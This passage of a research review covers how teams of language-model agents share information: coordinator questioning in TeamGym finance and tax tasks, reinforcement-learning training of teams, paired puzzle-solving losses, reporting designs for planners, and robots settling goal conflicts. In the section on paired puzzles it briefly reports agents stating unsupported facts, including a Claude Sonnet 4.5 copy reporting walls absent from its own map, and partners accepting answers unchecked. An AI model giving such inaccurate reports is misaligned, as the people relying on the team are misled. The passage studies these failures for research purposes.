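Park and colleagues tested two Qwen models on 59 finance problems. When each participant held one fact, groups succeeded 80.5 per cent of the time if they spoke in a fixed order and 62.7 per cent if a coordinator called on them. When one participant held all the facts but one, the rates were 67.8 and 36.4 per cent. The coordinator nearly always called on the right participants, but it asked about one fact and they answered only about that fact. When its questions were replaced with "It is your turn to contribute", success rose from 37.3 to 64.1 per cent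 with the facts concentrated, but only from 65.5 to 71.5 per cent with one fact each. A coordinator cannot ask for a fact it does not know exists, so it works better to have participants report everything relevant.

Some agents in the tax problems had none of the facts needed to solve them. When these agents were given documents anyway and all the agents replied at once, success fell from 69.7 to 22.5 per cent. Park and colleagues then reused the same messages but deleted those agents' contributions before the final decision, which raised success from 21.2 to 68.9 per cent. A final decision maker with the best rule would have ignored the useless messages, so the harm came from how the actual decision maker used them.

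Earlier speakers can also help by combining facts. Adding their correct inferences to the list of facts raised success by 15 to 18 points when a Qwen model made the final decision, but by only 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did. The inferences follow from the facts, so an ideal decision maker would gain nothing from them.

Members also need to know who knows what. In 29 problems about lawsuits, each participant had a public label describing its subject. When Park and colleagues shuffled the labels, the average score fell from 78 to 47 out of 100.

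### Training on the final decision

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce high-reward outputs more often. Park and colleagues used it to train teams of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and rewarded only the quality of the final answer.

When they trained the participants and the coordinator together on contract problems, the average score rose from 12.0 to 22.4 out of 100. After training, the coordinator questioned every participant in all the problems, up from 81 per cent, although it was not directly rewarded for this. In a separate run they trained the participants first and the coordinator afterwards, and the score rose from 12.1 to 23.3. Changing one rule at a time therefore did about as well here as changing both together, although it can leave a team stuck at a poor plan. The jointly trained coordinator asked questions of about 12 words, while the other coordinator's questions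 averaged 48 words and usually began by copying out the problem.

These scores come from the 36 problems that Park and colleagues used to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so they may be somewhat high. The gains did not carry over to 26 problems about merger agreements. The jointly trained coordinator still questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6.

Training worked better on financial problems in which the speakers chose who went next. On annual reports, Park and colleagues trained the models in teams of two or three and tested them in teams of four, and the score rose from 25.5 to 40.8. Yet 63 per cent of the needed facts appeared in the messages both before and after training, and GPT-5.5 did no better when it answered from the trained teams' messages than from the untrained teams' messages. The trained teams reached a final answer more often, which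 probably explains much of the gain.

### Pairs that could tell each other everything

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss in pairs. They gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes, family trees and timetables. Either one copy of a model saw the whole puzzle, or two copies each saw part of it and exchanged messages. On average, the pairs lost 28 per cent of the single copy's score. Expressed the same way, the communication gap in TeamGym is 36 per cent, but its teams were often larger, worked under message limits and received no credit for partly correct answers. Pairs lost most on mazes and other spatial puzzles, and stronger models lost less than weaker ones.

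Message limits explain very little of this loss. Messages had no maximum length, and an agent could describe its part of a 49-square maze in one message. The pairs could exchange messages up to 50 times. Only 4 per cent of conversations reached that cap, and excluding them reduces the loss from 28.1 to 27.4 per cent. A single agent that received both partial views kept 93 to 99 per cent of its score, so combining the views was not the main difficulty either.

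Sun and colleagues found four faults in the conversations. Agents stated things that neither view supported, did not ask for the information they lacked, did not write out what the two views showed together, and accepted answers without checking them. In one case, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns and reported walls where its own map had none, and its partner never questioned the report. Adding an instruction against each fault recovered about 38 per cent of the loss (margin of error 14 points) and shortened the average conversation from 18.2 turns to 15.9.

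Sun and colleagues use the idea of a loss from decentralization from Marschak's 1955 paper and prove that this loss cannot be negative if the single agent uses the best rule. Two models nevertheless did better in pairs than alone on one family of puzzles, so they were not using the best rule when they worked alone. Sun and colleagues also state that the loss is zero only if the messages are enough to reconstruct the whole puzzle. That condition is stronger than necessary, since the factory managers earned the full-information profit after one phone call even though the north manager never learned the south cost.

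GPT-5 scored 0.93 without the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano as a partner, but the two together averaged 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model went first. All these results come from pairs working on artificial puzzles, and larger teams or less structured work may produce different losses.

### Short reports and later reading

A coordinator that can go back to the records doesn't have to rely entirely on the first reports it receives. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, study what those reports should contain in that case. In their example, a service centre has twelve appointments but can handle only eleven itself, so it needs one outside provider. Each appointment has its own record listing the possible providers. A specialist reads each record and sends the coordinator a one-word report, yes or no.

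Each specialist could report either whether one named provider is available or whether any provider in its record is. Suppose each record lists ten providers, and each provider is available with probability 1/100, independently of the others. If the specialists each report on one named provider, the coordinator can name an available provider without reading any records 11 per cent of the time. Otherwise it has to read records until it finds one or has read them all. Over all cases, it reads 6.8 records on average. If the specialists report whether anyone is available, the coordinator always has to read a record before it can name a provider. But it reads only one record if any answer is yes and none if every answer is no, an average of 0.7.

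Ao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of allocation problems, the team needs no kinds of report besides these two. The best plan may give identical specialists different questions. They also prove that choosing reports to finish as many cases as possible at once can multiply the amount of reading needed later without limit. An exhaustive check of 207,632 reporting designs on small problems found the optima they had predicted.

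They divide a planner's probability of failure into two parts, V(H) + e(H), where H is everything the planner has received. V(H) is the lowest failure probability anyone could achieve with that information, and e(H) is the added probability of failure from using it badly. Reviewing a plan can reduce only e(H). In the tax problems, the useless messages raised e(H), because H still contained the needed facts. In another TeamGym run, a coordinator asked 15 questions and received only empty replies. Further thought could not have produced the missing figures, so that failure belongs to V(H).

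The theorems assume that reports are accurate and that records do not change in the meantime. The specialist agents observed by Park and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues often give inaccurate reports.

### Settling conflicts without negotiating

Agents can also fail to coordinate when they all have the same evidence. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, gave two to six simulated robots a shared map and asked each to reach a different goal. The team's cost is the number of steps until the last robot arrives. Each robot's language model ranks the goals, and the robots exchange rankings once. If two robots want the same goal, each separately names which robot should get it.

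In one conflict, robot 1 is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from another, while robot 2 is 4 steps from the contested goal and 8 from the other. The table gives the cost shown to the models, which includes penalties for disagreement.

| | Robot 2 names robot 1 | Robot 2 names robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 names robot 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Robot 1 names robot 2 | 11 | 5 |

Agreeing on either robot is person-by-person optimal, but only agreeing on robot 2 is team-optimal. A fixed rule that favours the lower-numbered robot always produces agreement, but here it produces agreement on robot 1, which is the worse choice.

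Sinishaw and colleagues tested seven small models on 100 maps, with five trials per map, producing 8,511 conflicts. The share of conflicts settled at the first attempt ranged from 60.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0 per cent for Gemma 4 12B, and exceeded 90 per cent for five of the models. Letting the models choose saved 0.3 to 2.8 steps on average compared with the fixed rule. Teams using the two Gemma models needed about 13.8 steps, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment of goals.

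High agreement did not guarantee a good result. Qwen2.5-VL teams settled 95.9 per cent of their conflicts at the first attempt, but needed 15.4 steps. They had more than twice as many conflicts as the Gemma models because their rankings were worse.

The robots in each team were copies of one model and had no separate evidence to combine, so the experiment does not test the kind of communication TeamGym requires. The task also has a simpler solution that needs no messages. Every robot has all the distances, and there are only 720 ways to assign six goals to six robots, one each. If each robot ran the same short program, with a fixed rule for ties, they would all choose the best assignment.
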